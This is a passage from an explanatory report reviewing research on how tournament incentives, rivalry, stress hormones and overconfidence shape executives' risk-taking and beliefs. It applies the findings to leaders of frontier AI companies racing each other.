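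The mathematical models of AI races gave conflicting answers about whether extra rivals increase the danger. The biathlon data suggest that they do, but with a large reservation. A biathlete who misses bears the whole penalty within minutes, and the other athletes benefit, whereas a catastrophe that hits everyone also harms the rivals of whoever caused it.

### Executives' pay gaps

Studies of executives have to rely on rougher measures. Kini and Williams (2012), in *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, measured the prize for becoming chief executive as the pay gap between the chief executive and the next layer of senior managers. Firms with larger gaps were riskier. They spent more intensively on research and development, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more, while investing less in physical capital. A separate analysis of financial firms also found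 more risk where the gap was larger.

A chief executive has already won that contest, but may still be competing for a better-paid post elsewhere. Coles, Li and Wang (2018) treated the chief executives of an industry as contestants for its top job. They found that when a chief executive's pay was further below the top of the industry, the firm did more research relative to its size, focused more narrowly and again had lower capital spending, according to *The Importance of Luck in Executive Promotion Tournaments* (DeVaro and Fung, 2024). More research is a risk to shareholders but may benefit everyone else, so these results show a willingness to accept uncertain outcomes without showing a willingness to endanger people.

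Pay gaps measure the size of the prize but don't show who is losing. *Rocking the Boat* tests the effect of losing more directly by studying contracts that pay chief executives according to how their firm performs against a group of peers. Firms whose chief executives were losing partway through the contract period took more risk in the rest of it than firms whose chief executives were winning. The difference was larger near the end of the period, and also when winning mattered more to the chief executive. The theory predicts both patterns, which are harder to explain by supposing that risky firms pay differently.

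The best evidence on harm to outsiders comes from the financial system. Nguyen, Suardi and Zhao (2025), in *Industry Tournament Incentives and the U.S. Financial Systemic Risk*, studied American financial firms from 1992 to 2021. They measured the gap between each chief executive's pay and that of the second-highest-paid chief executive among similarly sized firms in the industry, and estimated how much each firm's distress added to the risk to the whole financial system. When the pay gap was one standard deviation wider, the firm's contribution to that risk was higher by 36 percent of the average contribution, or by 49 percent on a measure based on more extreme losses. Firms with wider gaps also had thinner capital buffers and earned a larger share of their income from activities other than lending.

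However, part of this pattern is hard to explain with tournament theory. Nguyen and colleagues attribute 30 to 50 percent of the effect to firms taking similar risks to one another. If two banks hold the same assets, a crash hurts both and leaves their ranking unchanged, so a bank that wants to overtake the other should make a different bet. *Industry tournament incentives and differential risk taking* (Abdoh, 2023) also found that industry pay gaps increased exposure to market-wide risks more than to firm-specific risks. Chief executives may be competing to look good in a rising market, or copying the firms they hope to join. For catastrophic risk, this herding is worse than firms making different bets, because it removes the chance that a careful competitor will be unharmed when the others fail.

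Researchers also disagree about the effect on share-price crashes. Nguyen and colleagues found that financial firms with wider pay gaps had a higher risk of a crash. *The CEO's industry tournament and crash risk reduction* links the industry contest to a lower risk. It suggests one reason to expect restraint, which is that a chief executive hoping for a better job may pursue policies that improve the firm's financial performance.

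The contest may also affect what outsiders learn. According to *The Dark Side of Industry Tournament Incentives*, chief executives with more to gain in the industry contest manipulated earnings more, reported good news more often and reported bad news less often. A similar incentive in AI could lead a board or a regulator to underestimate the danger even if the executive's own estimate had not changed.

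### Rank with no money attached

Money alone gives people in a pay contest a reason to gamble. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, tested whether rank affects risk-taking when no money depends on it. In experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students, a ranking with no money attached increased risk-taking among professionals who were behind. Students who were behind took more risk only when rank determined their pay.

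An earlier draft by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) describes the experiment with 204 professionals, who averaged 11 years in the industry. Each started with 90 euros and divided the money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight periods. The safe asset paid 1.5 percent per period, and the risky one paid 3.6 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 percent. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. Some saw nothing about other people's results, while others saw an anonymous table after each period showing their rank in a group of six.

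Professionals who saw no ranking table invested an average of 87.8 percent of their wealth in the risky asset, compared with 104.1 percent among those who saw one. Those in first place invested about 95 percent either way. The difference came from the lower half of the table, where people in fourth, fifth and sixth place borrowed to invest between 116 and 120 percent. In a third version, the top three shared all the money and the bottom three got nothing. Average investment rose to 110.8 percent, but this was not a statistically significant increase over the unpaid ranking.

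This experiment separates the report's quantities better than the studies of firms can. The researchers told all participants the risky asset's average return and spread, and had them sample 30 returns before starting. The table of ranks added no information about the asset. The extra investment is therefore unlikely to have come from a lower estimate of the danger, although nobody asked participants for their estimates again once they had fallen behind. The professionals seem to have accepted more risk because they disliked being behind. That dislike would make the prize larger in the rule for going fast, though an outsider might easily describe it as a higher risk tolerance.

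In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) tested 330 professionals and 864 students. They found that publicly announcing winners or losers had only a minor effect on the professionals' risk-taking, because those who were behind already took more risk for the sake of their self-image.

The effect of rank on risk-taking may depend on what the ranking reflects. *Skill, effort, luck* (Krull, Pelster and Steinorth, 2024) reports an experiment in which people ranked last took about 17.6 percentage points more risk than people ranked first when rank reflected skill or effort. The difference was smaller when rank reflected luck. Rank also determined how much money people started with, so part of the effect may come from being poorer.

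Kirchler and colleagues cannot say whether the finance industry makes people care about rank or attracts people who already do. The same uncertainty applies to technology executives, so it is unclear whether years of competition change them. If competitive people choose competitive industries, an executive might have reacted to a league table the same way before joining the industry.

### What pay gaps and volatility leave out

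The studies of firms did not assign pay gaps at random, so one could object that risk causes the gaps. A fast-growing, uncertain industry may have to offer very high pay to get the best executives. It would then have wide pay gaps and volatile firms even if no executive gambled for rank.

DeVaro and Fung tested what determines the pay gaps between ranks inside firms. If a board sets the gap to motivate managers, it should widen the gap when luck matters more to promotion, because luck weakens the incentive to work. If the gap instead comes from other employers bidding for whoever is promoted, it should narrow with luck, because promotion is then a weaker sign of ability. The gap narrowed with luck in nearly 85 percent of firms, those in the middle of the size range, which suggests that the labour market sets it. Only in the smallest 13 percent of firms and the largest 2.5 percent, with assets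 above $112 billion, did boards appear to have set the gap to motivate managers. A gap that no board intended as a prize can still tempt managers to gamble, but it is more likely to reflect conditions that also affect the firm's risk.

*Industry Tournament Incentives and Corporate Hedging Policies* uses changes in how strictly American states enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Firms do not choose these changes, which alter a chief executive's chance of moving to a better-paid job without any change in the firm's own pay. The paper concludes that competition for better-paid jobs in the industry affects hedging, a firm's use of financial contracts to protect itself against losses. The link was weaker in firms run by their founders. Amodei and Altman both co-founded the companies they lead, so evidence about executives seeking another firm's top job probably applies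 less to them than evidence about people who dislike being behind.

Most of this research also fails to measure the extreme losses that matter for judging catastrophic risk. The University of Gothenburg's *Tournament incentives and the risk-taking behavior of financial agents* points out that earlier work on financial agents largely examined volatility and the rewards for coming top, and revealed little about the more extreme features of returns. Volatility rises with unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses. A lab that released its models on a less predictable schedule would look riskier on such a measure, while one that dropped a test for dangerous capabilities might not look riskier until something went wrong.

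Most importantly, these studies measure risk-taking rather than risk perception. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) mention entrepreneurs whose decisions to enter a market seem over-optimistic, and note that one of the two usual explanations for excessive risk-taking assumes fully rational people responding to poor incentives. Promotion contests may also select overconfident people, but that would not settle whether contestants take more or less risk, since *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that overconfident contestants can choose less risk than rational ones. A chief executive who makes a desperate bet after falling behind may correctly believe that it has a 31 percent chance of working, or may have come to believe that it can hardly fail.

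## Rivalry, arousal and prolonged stress

A contestant who is one unit behind in a tournament has the same incentive to gamble no matter who is in front, but real competitors often care a great deal about who it is. In *The Psychology of Rivalry*, Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010) define rivalry as a relationship in which beating a particular opponent matters more to a competitor than the money or reputation at stake would explain. This rivalry exists in the competitor's mind, so it can be one-sided, and contests settled long ago can strengthen it even if they have no bearing on the present one.

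### What turns a competitor into a rival

Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw tested the idea in American college basketball. They asked student sportswriters at 73 universities to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their team saw each opponent in its league as a rival. Players and coaches at 11 of the universities gave very similar ratings. Opponents in general saw some teams as stronger rivals than others, which explained 26 percent of the variation in the ratings. A team's general tendency to see opponents as rivals explained only about 5 percent, and the particular pairing explained half. Oregon State, for example, gave the University of Oregon the maximum score of 10, although its average rating was 5.5.

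Rivalry was stronger between teams that were near each other, had similar standing, had met often and had evenly matched records. Being in the same state added 2.4 points to a rivalry's rating, beyond the effect of distance, while a hundred extra past games added only about 0.9. Two teams' all-time record predicted rivalry better than their previous three seasons did, so rivalry seems to build slowly and outlast the conditions that created it. However, the ratings came from a single year, and leagues may schedule more games between teams that are already rivals.

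OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description well. Both are based in San Francisco, they sell similar products, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. But nobody has measured how strongly their leaders feel about each other. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw also warn that rivalry may work differently when competition never stops, as it does between firms. They cite research showing that firms competing in many of the same markets sometimes attack each other less because each fears retaliation. The feelings of rivalry may remain, so an outsider cannot judge them from the firms' conduct.

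### Taking more risk against a rival

American football coaches face some unusually clear gambles. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point or try to carry or throw the ball over the goal line for two. In the data that To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Going for It on Fourth Down*, the kick succeeded 98.6 percent of the time and the two-point attempt 45.7 percent, so the kick was worth an average of 0.99 points and the gamble 0.91. Coaches face another gamble on fourth down, the last of a team's four chances to advance ten yards. They can kick the ball, or try to gain the remaining distance and risk giving the other team the ball in a better position.

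To and colleagues examined 11,076 decisions about whether to try for two points after a touchdown and 35,870 fourth-down decisions, from 2002 to 2010. They accounted for the score, the time remaining, the teams' rankings and, on fourth down, field position. Teams tried for two points after 6.7 percent of touchdowns against one of their great rivals and 4.9 percent against other opponents, a relative increase of 37 percent. On fourth down they gambled 13.0 percent of the time against rivals and 12.1 percent against others, a relative increase of 7 percent. They were no more likely to succeed when they gambled against a rival.

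These effects are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 percent of the touchdowns came in games between top-ten rivals, so the 37 percent increase amounts to roughly ten extra attempts in the whole dataset. Both effects appeared only when To and colleagues adjusted for differences between teams and between seasons. They argue that the adjustment is needed because some teams gamble far more than others. That is reasonable, but the finding would be more secure if it did not depend on the adjustment.

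Their laboratory experiment found a much larger effect. They recruited students at the University of Arizona who felt strong loyalty to it and strong rivalry with Arizona State University, and analysed results from 137 of them. Each student played a card game against an opponent who was secretly working for the researchers. The opponent wore either an Arizona State hat or one from the University of Colorado, which Arizona fans do not consider much of a rival. Before playing, the students spent five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities.

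In each round, a player faced 32 cards, of which 30 were worth 10 points each and two wiped out the round's winnings. The player turned over cards one at a time and could stop at any point. Someone who plans to stop after *k* cards avoids both bad ones with probability

(32 − *k*)(31 − *k*)/992,

and the expected score is 10*k* times that. It is highest at 10 or 11 cards, at about 47 points. Students facing the Colorado fan turned over an average of 17 cards a round, which has an expected score of 36 points if the cards are in random order. Those facing the Arizona State fan turned over 20, which has an expected score of 27. Most students were already taking more risk than the odds justified, and rivalry made them take still more.

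To and colleagues suggest two reasons, physical arousal and a focus on gains. The students' heart rates rose by about 8 beats per minute against a rival and 3 against a non-rival, and those whose heart rates rose more turned over more cards. Sweating, another sign of arousal, also increased with rivalry but did not predict how many cards people turned over. As for the focus on gains, students who had faced a rival agreed more strongly with statements about achieving success, but their concern with avoiding losses was no different. In terms of the rule for going fast, rivalry seems to have made the prize bigger without making the loss smaller. However, the students responded to these statements after the game, so turning over a lot of cards may have caused the focus on gains.

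The students knew how many bad cards there were, which suggests that rivalry changed their tolerance for risk rather than their estimate of it. But To and colleagues had rigged four of the five rounds so that no bad card could appear until very late. Students who kept winning may have begun to think the game was safer than the instructions implied, but the researchers didn't ask them about this.

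Arousal alone may not make people take more risk. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to play a version of the same card game with or without competition. Competition raised arousal but had no overall effect on risk-taking. One difference between the two experiments is that the Arizona students had a reason to want to beat their opponent.

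### Breaking rules to beat a rival

Rivalry also affects how far people will go to win. *Whatever it takes* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league. Referees showed an average of 6.0 yellow cards in matches between teams from the same city and 4.3 in other matches. For red cards, given for more serious offences, the averages were 0.50 and 0.33. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how close the teams were in the league, crowd size and the referee's strictness. Referees may have expected trouble in local derbies and punished it more readily, but experiments without referees also suggest that rivalry makes people go further to win.

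In one experiment, students at Ohio State University advised a stranger on which of two options would pay the stranger more. A successful lie would earn the student 80 cents instead of 40. Half of the students lied when they thought the stranger was from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, compared with 12 percent when the stranger was supposedly from another university. Disliking the other university did not explain the difference.

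In another experiment, adults recruited online played a car dealership owner who had a $25,000 offer for some used equipment and hoped to get more from a competitor. When the competitor was an evenly matched rival of 20 years, 56 percent of participants deceived the competitor about the offer, compared with 33 percent when the competitor was a newcomer. Outright lies about the figure were almost equally common in the two groups. The difference came from vaguer deception, such as hinting at several offers or calling the existing one very strong, which 28 percent used against a rival and 8 percent against a newcomer.

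Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues attribute these effects to self-worth and status, which depend more on the result when the opponent is a rival. People then focus on beating the opponent and worry less about how they do it. This evidence concerns conduct, and it counts slightly against a change in belief, since the dealers who exaggerated their offer knew what it really was. At AI companies, the same tendency might lead executives who privately see the danger clearly to make vague and flattering statements about safety.

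### Few bidders and little time

*Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making* (Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) examined "auction fever" in live and internet auctions, where money was at stake. According to Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, the study found that people were more likely to exceed the limits they had set themselves when they faced a few other bidders than when they faced many. Bidders can more easily come to see their opponents as rivals when there are only one or two of them.

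In the biathlon data, by contrast, athletes skied faster when more opponents were close to them. The number of competitors can affect both people's chances of winning and their emotions, and not necessarily in the same direction. Executives in an industry with only a few frontier labs might therefore feel less pressure from crowding and more from personal rivalry.

Time pressure seems to strengthen the effect of rivalry. Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, measured online bidders' motives as they bid. They had a stronger desire to win, even when winning was expensive and brought no strategic benefit, when they faced head-to-head rivalry and time pressure together. Lindner and colleagues found that publicly announcing winners and losers had little effect on finance professionals, though an audience might be expected to add to the excitement.

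Some economists doubt that auction fever exists, and it may fade when more money is at stake. But Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw mention an expensive example, in which the medical device maker Boston Scientific overpaid for another company, Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. A company can overpay because it misjudges what it is buying or because it cares too much about winning. Malhotra's findings support the explanation about winning, since the bidders wanted to win even when it did them no good.

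Football coaches and auction bidders decide in seconds or minutes, while an AI company takes months to train a model and usually discusses its release at length. To and colleagues suggest that rivalry might have less effect on decisions that people make in advance or over a longer period. If so, rivalry would most affect an AI company's hurried decisions, such as whether to shorten a round of testing because a rival has just announced a launch.

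### Eight days of stress hormones

Prolonged stress may affect people differently from short bursts of excitement. The body releases the hormone cortisol under stress, particularly in situations that are new, uncertain or hard to control. John Coates and colleagues found that the cortisol levels of traders in the City of London rose by 68 percent over eight days as markets became more volatile.

In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014) set out to reproduce this increase with hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, in a trial with 36 volunteers. The volunteers took pills for two eight-day periods, with a break in between. Some took hydrocortisone in one period and a placebo in the other, while the rest took the placebo both times. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking which. On the first and last days of each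 period, the volunteers chose between lotteries with real payouts and known odds.

On the first day, a large rise in cortisol had no significant effect on their choices. By the last day they were much more cautious. Kandasamy and colleagues described their attitude to risk with a formula in which *x* pounds are worth *x*<sup>*r*</sup> to the person receiving them. Under this formula, a 50 percent chance of winning £100 is worth the same as a certain payment of

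£100 × 0.5<sup>1/*r*</sup>.

The value of *r* was 0.50 with the placebo and 0.35 after eight days of raised cortisol. The volunteers would therefore have exchanged the gamble for £25 on the placebo but only £14 after the raised cortisol. Men also gave small probabilities even more weight than people usually do. If that carried over to disasters, a stressed executive might worry more about a remote catastrophe, although weighting a known probability heavily is different from estimating an unknown one.

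Prolonged stress therefore appears to have the opposite effect to the one rivalry had in the card game. But the sample was only 36 people, who took pills at home under no particular threat. Their heart rates didn't change, though they might have under real stress. In the paper's example lotteries, the worst result was to win nothing, so the experiment is better evidence of people's attitude to missing a gain than of their attitude to causing harm.

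Other research on stress hormones is inconsistent. The systematic review *Do stress hormones influence choice?* describes some experiments in which hydrocortisone increased risk-taking, others in which it had no effect, and one in which people became less risk-seeking when only gains were at stake. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, people who had just been through a stressful experience were more willing to give up a guaranteed 10 Swiss francs for a chance of winning 20, but the effect was gone when the researchers tested people later. To and colleagues found that rivalry had no significant effect on testosterone or cortisol in their card players. They suspect that journals' preference for positive results has made hormones look more influential than they are.

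In an experiment by Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, both hormones led to riskier choices, but only testosterone made people more optimistic about prices. The review *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* suggests that testosterone may work partly by making people too hopeful about outcomes, while cortisol acts on the appetite for risk itself. It adds that nearly all the subjects in this research were men. The testosterone findings are the only hormonal evidence here of a change in belief. They give little reason to think that competition causes such a change, because To and colleagues found no rise in testosterone from facing a rival.

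Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues put 55 of their 75 participants under stress in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (2014). Stress affected choices between gambles with known odds, but not people's dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so results from gambles with known odds may not apply to it.

Stress may also shorten people's time horizons, though apparently only briefly. In an experiment by Haushofer and colleagues (2021), a stressful experience and a dose of hydrocortisone both led people to choose smaller, earlier rewards 3 to 9 percent more often, although the statistical support depended on the method of calculation. In a similar experiment by Riis Vestergaard and colleagues (2018), hydrocortisone had no such effect on people who made their choices 195 minutes after taking it.

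### From days to years in office

Even if years of competition make executives more averse to risk, as eight days of cortisol did with the volunteers, their companies would not necessarily become safer, because the risk they avoid may be losing the company rather than harming other people. Suppose a company will certainly be worth 60 if it keeps pace with its rivals. If it holds back for the sake of safety, it has an 80 percent chance of being worth 100, because customers may reward its caution, and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing. With *r* at 0.50, holding back is worth the same as a certain 64, so the executive holds back. If stress lowers *r* to 0.35, holding back is worth only 53, so the executive keeps pace, and greater caution about losing the company has increased the danger to everyone else.

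The experiments also provide little evidence about how long these effects last. Arousal passes within minutes or hours, and Kandasamy and colleagues gave their volunteers hydrocortisone for only eight days. Over several years, people might adapt to constant pressure, or those who handle it badly might leave, so that the remaining executives are unusually resistant to stress. Rivalry seems the most likely of these effects to grow over the years, because it builds on a shared history. Each new launch can set off another short burst of arousal, and a leader who has spent a decade competing with the same few people may care more about beating them than at the start, even if the leader's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

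Evidence on chief executives' health does cover years, and Borgschulte, Guenzel, Liu and Malmendier link pressure at work to faster ageing and earlier death. This is good reason to believe that high pay and status do not protect executives from strain, which a laboratory experiment with students could not establish. But we cannot tell from ageing or mortality what an executive thought the risks were. Two people could suffer equally from the same job, one because they feared what their company was doing and the other because they feared losing to a rival. An executive who sees a catastrophic danger clearly and carries on anyway might even age faster than one who has stopped believing in it.

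## Overconfidence among chief executives

How executives handle their own money may be better evidence of their beliefs than their health, which reveals little. Economists have tried to infer executives' beliefs from the stock options they keep, the words journalists use about them and the forecasts they make. Most of this research looks for overconfidence, a term that covers three different errors.

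### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use a ten-question quiz to separate three kinds of overconfidence. A student who answers three questions correctly but thinks she got five has overestimated her score. If she thinks she came top when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. Someone who is surer of an estimate than their record justifies is overprecise, and considers too narrow a range of outcomes. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90 percent sure contain a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

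People who make one of these errors don't necessarily make the others. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose a student expects to score 5 on a quiz, finds it hard and scores 2, like most of the class. She isn't sure how she did, so a sensible guess is between 2 and 5, perhaps 3.5. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps 4. Her reasoning is sound, but she has overestimated her score and wrongly placed herself below average.

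Making a powerful AI system safe is presumably hard, so on this theory the leaders of frontier labs would overestimate their own chance of success but would not each conclude that their rivals were worse at it. Yet Amodei's case for staying at the front rests on his company being more careful than others, and Tan's model shows how dangerous such a belief could be if the leaders of every lab held it. Amodei may be right about his own company. But if most leaders believed the same of theirs, the difficulty of the task would not explain their belief.

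### Finance chiefs and the size of a bad year

For rare disasters, overprecision is probably the most important of the errors, because a disaster lies at the edge of the range of outcomes a person expects, or outside it. Overprecision is also the most persistent of the errors. Moore and Healy report that changing how a question is asked affects how overprecise people are, but does not make them underprecise.

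*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, provides the best evidence on executives. It uses quarterly surveys of American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, from 2001 to 2011. Each executive forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index and gave a low and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low figure and the same chance that it would exceed the high one. If these ranges had been accurate, the return would have landed within them about 80 percent of the time, but it did so in only 36.3 percent of more than 13,300 forecasts. The executives' low figure was, on average, a loss of 2.7 percent, while the equivalent figure based on actual returns from 1950 to 2011 was a loss of 13.4 percent.

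Only 5 to 8 percent of the executives invited to each survey replied, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to reply. Everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same market return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to only 40 overlapping tests, and the hit rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. However, Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki found the same hit rate, 36.3 percent, among Japanese chief executives. The American executives who were most overprecise about the market were also overprecise about their own firms' projects.

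An error of this size can make a rare disaster almost disappear from view. Suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution, that executives are right about the average, and that they underestimate the spread by the same proportion at the extremes as in the middle. An 80 percent range then extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the average, as the executive perceives them. A range that captures only 36.3 percent of outcomes extends just 0.47 true standard deviations. So

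perceived spread ÷ true spread = 0.47 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.37.

A result at least two standard deviations below the average has a 2.3 percent chance of occurring. An executive who estimates the standard deviation at 0.37 times its true value would put the same threshold about 5.4 standard deviations below the average (2 ÷ 0.37) and the chance at roughly one in 35 million.

The table compares this error with ordinary optimism, where an executive estimates the spread correctly but expects results half a standard deviation too good. The last column repeats the calculation for a distribution in which extreme outcomes are much more common (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), assuming the executive knows its shape.

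| True chance of a bad outcome | As the optimist sees it | With too narrow a spread, normal distribution | With too narrow a spread, more frequent extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 16% | 9% | 9% |
| 16% | 7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 2.3% | 0.6% | about 1 in 35 million | 0.1% |

The choice of distribution makes little difference for common setbacks, but it changes the answer for the rare one by a factor of tens of thousands, so one in 35 million is not a measurement of what executives believe. Ben-David and colleagues did not ask about events that rare. They found that yearly share returns are reasonably close to a normal distribution, but nobody knows the distribution of outcomes from advanced AI. Even in the last column, though, the executive underestimates the danger by a factor of more than 20. The normal distribution gives a similar result with data from the survey's calmest period, 2003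 to 2006, when 59 percent of returns fell within the executives' ranges. A 2.3 percent chance then looks to the executive like about one in 1,000.

Returns exceeded the executives' high figure about as often as they fell below the low one, 33 percent of the time against 31. An overprecise leader might therefore underrate the chance of an extraordinary success as well as the chance of a catastrophe. In the rule for going fast, this error favours speed when the prize is fairly ordinary, such as next year's revenue, and the harm is extreme. If the prize is also unlikely, the error could make the leader less interested in racing.

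A leader can expect a catastrophe and still be overprecise about how it will arrive. Suppose the head of a lab expects a clear warning sign 12 months before a system becomes dangerous, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and the company needs 6 months to respond. The leader would put the chance of getting less than 6 months' warning at about 0.1 percent. If this leader is as overprecise as the finance chiefs, the true standard deviation is 5.4 months and the chance is 13 percent.

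### Options held too long

Few chief executives fill in surveys like this, so most researchers look at what they do with their stock options. An option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Chief executives cannot sell their options or legally hedge them, and they already depend on the company for salary and reputation, so a cautious one should cash them in once the share price has risen far enough.

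*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) studied 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. It classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least once, they kept a stock option until its final year even though the share price was at least 40 percent above the exercise price when that year began. These executives made an acquisition in 16 percent of their years in the sample, compared with 11 percent for the others, and their odds of making one were 65 percent higher. In the three days around the announcement of a bid, the bidder's shares lost an average of 0.90 percent relative to the return predicted from the market's movement if the chief executive was overconfident, compared with 0.12 percent for other chief executives.

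The executives' returns suggest that they did not keep their options because of good news that outsiders lacked. Malmendier and Tate calculated that, on average, the executives would have earned slightly more by cashing in between one and five years earlier and putting the money in the S&P 500. The link between keeping options and making acquisitions was also clear only among the executives who had lost by waiting, although the difference between them and those who had gained was not statistically significant.

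Risk tolerance is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argue that a chief executive who was indifferent to risk would still choose good deals, and investors would welcome them. Late exercisers also tended to favour acquisitions in unrelated industries, which spread a company's risks, and to avoid paying with shares. By the same argument, an executive who enjoyed risk would have no reason to do either. This is reasonable, but nobody measured how these executives felt about risk, so it has to be inferred from their deals. A belief that the company was worth more than its share price explains the whole pattern more simply.

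Malmendier and Tate checked their option-based measure of overconfidence against press coverage. They counted articles in five business publications that called a chief executive confident or optimistic, and articles that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Chief executives with more confident articles than cautious ones had 1.8 times the odds of making their first acquisition at any given time. But the correlation between the press and option measures was only about 0.1, so each must reflect a lot besides overconfidence. In 55 percent of the confident articles, the confidence came from the executives' own statements, which may have been public relations. A chief executive who warned about AI catastrophe would probably look cautious on the press measure, whatever they privately thought.

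In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) used a consulting firm's assessments of 67 people who later ran public companies, based on interviews lasting about four hours. The nine who went on to hold options too long had scored lower for listening, openness to criticism, organisation, analytical skill and general ability. That fits what psychologists know about overconfident people, but nine people is a very small sample, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself. The paper also confirms Malmendier and Tate's (2005) finding that investment depends more heavily on the firm's cash flow when the chief executive holds options too long.

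The option measure therefore seems to detect a real belief that the company will do well. An executive can be too optimistic about the company's share price and still correctly judge the harm its products might do to strangers. The measure is also hard to apply to the founder of a private AI company, who may have few chances to sell shares and a good reason to keep control.

### Who enters and who gets promoted

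Competition could fill an industry with overconfident leaders by selecting for them, without making any individual more confident, and this selection may start with the decision to found a company. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs in the 1980s and found that 81 percent gave their own business at least a 70 percent chance of success. Only 39 percent gave the same chance to any business like theirs. In a 1999 experiment, Camerer and Lovallo let people choose whether to enter a contest that depended either on skill or on chance. More people entered when skill counted, and those who had volunteered knowing that it would count seemed to forget that their opponents had also volunteered because they thought themselves skilled. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect.

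Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation. Heath and Tversky argued earlier that people like to bet on their own judgement in areas where they feel competent, which would be a preference rather than a mistaken belief. In later experiments, too many people entered contests when the task was easy and too few when it was hard, as Moore and Healy's theory would predict. Founding a frontier lab is hard, so overplacement may explain the number of labs less well than the number of restaurants.

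Promotion inside companies can also select overconfident people. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which a board that cares only about the firm's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. This happens because managers who underestimate risk take more of it, and whoever has the best results among those competing for the job is likely to have taken a lot of risk and been lucky.

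Promotion based on results can favor overconfident managers. In a simple example, ten equally able managers compete for one promotion, which goes to whoever gets the best result. Eight choose projects whose results have a standard deviation of 1. The other two are overconfident and choose projects with a standard deviation of 2, which they think are just as safe. The average result is the same for all ten, but one of the two overconfident managers wins 43 percent of the time, although they make up only 20 percent of the candidates. If winners of such contests then compete for a higher post, and four of the ten finalists are overconfident, one of those four wins 69 percent of the time.

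If one overconfident candidate competes against one who is not, each wins half the time, so selection favors overconfidence only when the field is larger. Only a few frontier labs remain, but their leaders came from a much larger field of founders and researchers, and most of the selection may have happened before the present race began.

The same contest would favour managers who saw the risk correctly and liked it. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* cites research by Graham and colleagues showing that chief executives are more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general public. Selection could account for both differences. Selection can also change how a company behaves even if its market stays the same. In Malmendier and Tate's sample, for example, Colgate-Palmolive made no acquisitions in four years under a chief executive who never held an option to its final year, and four acquisitions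 in the next 11 years under a successor who did.

### The same executives over time

No study seems to have measured the same executive's confidence before and after competition increased, but *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) comes closer than most. It uses 14,800 forecasts from the survey of finance chiefs, extended to more recent years, and follows individuals who answered repeatedly.

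When the actual return fell outside an executive's range, the executive widened the next range by an average of 2 percentage points, from about 12 to about 14. A range that reflected the market's history would have been about 41 points wide. Executives also learned less over time, widening their ranges by 3 points after the first miss and not at all after the ninth. Those who were most overprecise at the start widened their ranges by about 3 percent after a miss, compared with 24 percent among the least overprecise.

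Boutros and colleagues show that a rational person who started out far too sure of the answer would behave in roughly this way. They do not relate the changes to competition, so their results are mainly evidence against the idea that experience corrects overprecision. These executives learned little even though they saw a clear result every year, and the head of an AI company never gets such a result about catastrophes.

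Success may change people more than competition itself does. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, which found that German stock market forecasters became more overconfident after their forecasts had succeeded. If the same is true of executives, a race would make its winners surer of themselves as their influence grew. Winning would have caused this change in belief, and the losers in the same race might have become less confident.

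### Why boards may want overconfident leaders

Overconfident chief executives may be good for their companies. Galasso and Simcoe reasoned that chief executives innovate partly to prove their ability, and that those who underestimate the chance of failure will try to innovate more often. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* describes their test of 627 chief executives at 290 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. The overconfident ones spent about 15 percent more on research and development. Their firms had 25 to 35 percent more patents, with frequently cited patents given extra weight, and were more likely to move into new areas of technology.

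The effect was larger in more competitive industries, but this does not mean that competition made the executives more confident. In Galasso and Simcoe's model, success in a competitive market is better proof of ability and earns a larger reward, so an executive who is already overconfident has more reason to innovate. Competition and overconfidence would then strengthen each other's effects on conduct.

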